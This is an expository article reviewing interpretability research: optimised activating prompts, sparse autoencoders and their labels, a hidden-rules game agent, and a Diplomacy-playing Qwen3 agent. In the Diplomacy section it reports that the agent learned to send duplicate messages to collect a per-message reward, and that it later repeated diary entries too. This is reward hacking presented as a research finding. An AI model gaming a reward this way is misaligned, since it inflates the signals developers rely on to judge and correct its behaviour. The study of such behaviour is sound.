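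The search also found the misspelling "exmaple", the Spanish "ejemplo" and doubled phrases such as "ie for example", which ordinary text rarely contains. At a surprise of about 4, optimised prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than the best dataset examples from 500 million tokens.

The strongest activations give a misleading picture of the neuron, as they do with images. Activations above 5 come mainly from example phrases, but many unrelated prompts produce lower activations. A single run could also have missed the pattern, since the highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs. For a neuron in an earlier layer, Thompson and colleagues found prompts that activated it more strongly than the dataset examples did, but they could not work out what those prompts had in common.

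### Is readable text more informative?

Later work has tried to make the prompts more natural. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) paused the search at intervals and had GPT-4o rewrite the candidates. In another version, they kept the tokens with the highest activations and had a second language model fill in the rest. They tested both versions on 205 features from sparse autoencoders, counting only reasonably fluent text. Plain EPO beat the strongest dataset examples on 95% of the features, and both new versions beat plain EPO on most features.

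In one of their cases, the optimised prompts helped to check a feature's published description, which was misleading. GPT-4o failed to activate the feature strongly when working from that description, and the optimised prompts showed that the feature responded mostly to the number "1". In another task, the search had to make "rash" more likely than "sound" as a description of a politician's healthcare plan. It produced a garbled sentence about shingles and fever, which raised the probability of "rash" in its medical sense.

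Readable text may matter less for interpretation than this work assumes. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, had three raters judge how clearly prompts conveyed the patterns of 60 features. Penalising improbable text made no significant difference to their ratings. Prompts with higher activations were easier to interpret, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had found no such link for images. But one rater was a co-author, and all three had an explanation of each feature in front of them, so the ratings don't show whether someone could discover a pattern from the prompts alone.

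Cardoso and colleagues also found that the gradient estimate is a poor predictor of which token swaps will improve a prompt. Tokens it ranked highly were hardly more likely to help than lower-ranked tokens in its top 1,024, though they accounted for more of the largest improvements. Their method starts with prompts generated from the model's next-token predictions, then mixes gradient-based swaps with swaps to tokens that the model assigns high probability. It reached higher activations than EPO on 78.6% of 486 features.

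Fluency still matters for judging whether a prompt resembles text the model would receive in use. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that optimised prompts contain rare tokens and that simple probes can easily distinguish the activations these prompts produce from those produced by natural text. Geirhos and colleagues had found something similar for optimised images.

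Each search also covers only one part of a model. Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per search, so going through 262,000 features would take eight months on one processor. Running the model once over a large body of text and recording all the features together takes much less computing time.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Sparse autoencoders, which Colin and colleagues used on vision transformers, rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions. If x is the list of activations for one token, the encoder computes a longer list z that contains no negative numbers, and the decoder adds up the directions in the amounts that z gives:

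x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Here b is a constant list. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + β(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second favours using few directions. Suppose x is (3, 4), b is zero and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two together rebuild x exactly with amounts of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third alone rebuilds it exactly with an amount of 5. If β is 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single direction.

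A feature is one entry of z together with its direction. The objective rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, so researchers have to work out what each feature means after training. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they usually summarise what a feature's dataset examples have in common. A language model often writes the label. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a way to score labels, in which a second model uses the label to predict where the feature should be active. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's real activity. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead adds the feature to a model's activations and has the model name the concept.

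Even an accurate label does not indicate how much a feature affects the output. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers copied the values of five features from one prompt into another. This never changed GPT-2's preferred verb when they used a standard autoencoder, and changed it in 9% of cases with the most successful variant. Five features may be too few to carry the difference between the prompts.

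### An agent that has to guess the rule

When a game has a known solution, researchers can compare features with that solution. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the Game of Hidden Rules, in which an agent clears a board of nine objects by putting each into the correct bucket out of four. Each episode used one of two rules.

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
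|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent was a small transformer, the same type of network as a language model. It saw its earlier moves and whether the game had accepted them, but not which rule applied. The rules give different answers for every shape, so one move is enough to show which rule applies. A sensible agent tries one rule and switches if the game rejects the move, making half a mistake per episode on average. The trained agent often played this way, usually trying rule 2 first.

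Tan and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations from which the agent chose its moves. In one episode under rule 1, the agent put a triangle in bucket 2, and features associated with triangles and bucket 2 were active. After the game rejected the move, the agent put a triangle in bucket 3, and the bucket 3 features became active instead. Another feature was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeded about half the time, as expected for a first guess. A third feature was active when the agent put a square in bucket 2, which was always correct. That makes sense if the agent used rule 1 only after the game had rejected rule 2.

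The features therefore follow the change of strategy. However, the autoencoder's objective included an extra term that rewarded predicting the agent's actions, so it is less surprising that features match those actions.

The features are also less precise as a group than individually. For each bucket, the researchers selected features that were right at least 80% of the time. Together these features covered every decision to use that bucket, but when at least one of them was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time. For example, if two features are each active on ten decisions, they might both be right on the same eight and each be wrong on a different two. Each is then 80% precise, but together they are active on 12 decisions and right on eight, or 67%. Adding more features of this kind lowers the figure further.

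Most of these features describe the agent's move, which is already visible. A feature for "rule 2 has failed" would explain more. To look for one, a researcher could copy the activations that follow a rejected move into an episode where the game accepted the first move. If the agent then switched rules for no visible reason, the copied activations would contain its conclusion about the rule. Tan and colleagues did not intervene in this way, so their evidence is weaker than the evidence from editing routes in Sokoban.

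### Two training runs of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven powers compete for territory. Players negotiate before they move, but they don't have to keep their promises. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-235B to play France. The agent could send messages, write a diary, look up the legal moves and submit orders.

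The model earned a point for each supply centre (the territories that decide the game) it gained and lost a point for each one it lost. It also earned a smaller bonus for holding more centres than at the start, and 0.02 for each message it sent while the powers were planning moves. Training compared episodes in groups of 16 that shared a random seed for the other players, and made the choices from above-average episodes more likely.

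The researchers trained the model twice, and it improved in only one of the runs. They analysed 1,800 episodes from the two runs, totalling 114 gigabytes of data, and took most of their results from the 900 in the successful run.

Yan and colleagues passed the agent's transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and recorded which of the 262,000 features in a published sparse autoencoder became active. An active "Napoleon" feature therefore shows that Gemma represents something in the agent's text as related to Napoleon. It does not identify which part of Qwen3, the agent's model, produced the text. A practical advantage of the method is that it does not require access to the agent's weights.

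To find behaviour that changed, they added up each feature's activity over the agent's own text in an episode and correlated the total with the training step. They used several measures, among them Spearman correlation, which compares ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of observations and d is the difference between an observation's two ranks. Suppose a feature's totals at five successive steps are 2, 3, 9, 8 and 12. Their ranks are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A total can also rise because the agent writes more, which may be one reason about 60% of the features rose during training.

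A language model then labelled the features that had changed most and rated how interesting each was. Single features were often too narrow to be useful, so another step grouped similar ones. One group combined four features related to Napoleonic and imperial role-play.

For comparison, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten each episode from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, and then summarise each batch of 36 episodes. Claude Opus 4.5 read the batch summaries and suggested how the agent's behaviour had changed.

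### What the features and the summaries found

The summaries captured broad changes in the agent, which became more hostile to Germany, took more risks in its opening moves, made fewer errors with its tools and proposed peace just before attacking. The features showed habits of wording that the summaries largely missed, including royal titles, ultimatums, changes of language, garbled text and mid-thought corrections.

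The two methods process the text at different scales, which probably explains most of this. The autoencoder worked on passages of 1,024 tokens, which are too short to connect a promise with an attack several moves later. A summary of a game can connect the two, but it is likely to leave out the phrase "your Imperial Majesty".

In the most interesting finding, one feature revealed that the agent had begun to send duplicate messages, an easy way to collect the 0.02 reward. While checking this, the researchers noticed that it had also begun to repeat its diary entries, which earned nothing. Keyword searches confirmed both kinds of repetition. Yan and colleagues suggest that behaviour learned for a reward can spread to similar actions that earn none. This is plausible, but evidence from one training run cannot rule out a general tendency towards repetition.

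Features also separated the failed run from the successful one at about the sixth training step, three steps before the rewards diverged. Nearly all of the separation came from a single feature, for correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. Counting calls to that tool would presumably have given the same warning, but only if someone already knew that the tool mattered.

### Convincing descriptions and useful ones

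Yan and colleagues first asked three developers of the Diplomacy environment to rate 54 of these hypotheses about training. The developers found 90% of the hypotheses from summaries helpful, compared with 85% of those from grouped features and 63% of those from single features.

The researchers then tested whether the hypotheses improved predictions. They gave three language models two passages of 250 tokens, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. Each model answered once without a hypothesis and once with one. Predictions improved significantly with 26 of 29 grouped features (90%), 9 of 20 single features (45%) and 3 of 14 hypotheses from the summaries (21%).

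The 90% is less impressive than it looks because of how the researchers chose the passages. For a habit that grew during training, they took the late passage from a place where the feature was active but chose the early one at random. A model told which habit to look for will then often choose correctly, even if the habit was just as common early on. It is somewhat reassuring that the average improvement was about the same, 7 to 8 points, when both passages were random. But the best grouped features improved accuracy by 34 to 53 points, and the paper gives no separate figure for groups with random passages.

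In a second user study, 32 volunteers did the same kind of task, with 12 hypotheses from grouped features and six from the summaries. Without a hypothesis, people were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The table shows some of the results with a hypothesis.

| What the hypothesis says about later play | Source | Correct | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More talk of "my territory" and "your domain" | Features | 100% | +52 |
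| More hostility to Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
| More imperial role-play | Features | 83% | +35 |
| More explicit exchanges of favours | Features | 46% | −2 |
| More use of foreign languages | Features | 20% | −28 |
| Less trouble submitting orders | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

Seven of the 12 hypotheses from features raised accuracy, but only one of the six from summaries did. The developers had rated the summaries' hypotheses as the most helpful, so their ratings poorly predicted what would help people with this task. However, the task puts broad hypotheses at a disadvantage, because nobody can tell from 250 tokens whether the agent now survives longer.

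The hypothesis about foreign languages shows that automated checks cannot replace tests with people. A similar hypothesis raised the language models' accuracy by 34 points but lowered people's accuracy. In several of the pairs they saw, neither passage contained a foreign language, so the hint could not help them.

These figures are rough because the study collected 277 answers, which leaves about eight with each hypothesis, and a few different answers could reverse some of the results. Every change in the table also uses the same 48% baseline, so some hypotheses may have done well because their passages were easy to tell apart anyway.

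### Ten habits in an untrained agent's instructions

If the habits that grew during training help the agent win, an untrained model should play better when told to adopt them. Yan and colleagues added ten habits, with three examples of each, to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65.

They report a t-statistic of 2.91 from 20 games, ten with the extra instructions and ten without. A value that high would make chance an unlikely explanation. But if the spreads they give (8.06 and 2.24) are standard deviations, ten games in each group give a t of about 2.06, just below the usual threshold for significance. With 20 games in each group, t would be about 2.91.

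The evidence linking the features to the gain is also weak. The paper attributes all ten habits to grouped features, but two of them, hostility to Germany and calculated risk-taking, match hypotheses from the summaries. One example under "Calculated Risk-Taking" recommends safe moves and avoiding early conflict. The instructions also included exchanges of favours and formal pacts, neither of which had helped people tell late play from early play. Since the researchers added everything at once, the gain could come from one or two of the habits, or just from 30 sample messages that show how to negotiate.

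A fairer comparison would give the control group equally long instructions, with messages taken from early in training. If the group given the late habits still won, those habits probably helped the trained agent improve. To learn how the trained agent produces them, researchers would have to examine and alter Qwen3's own activations.
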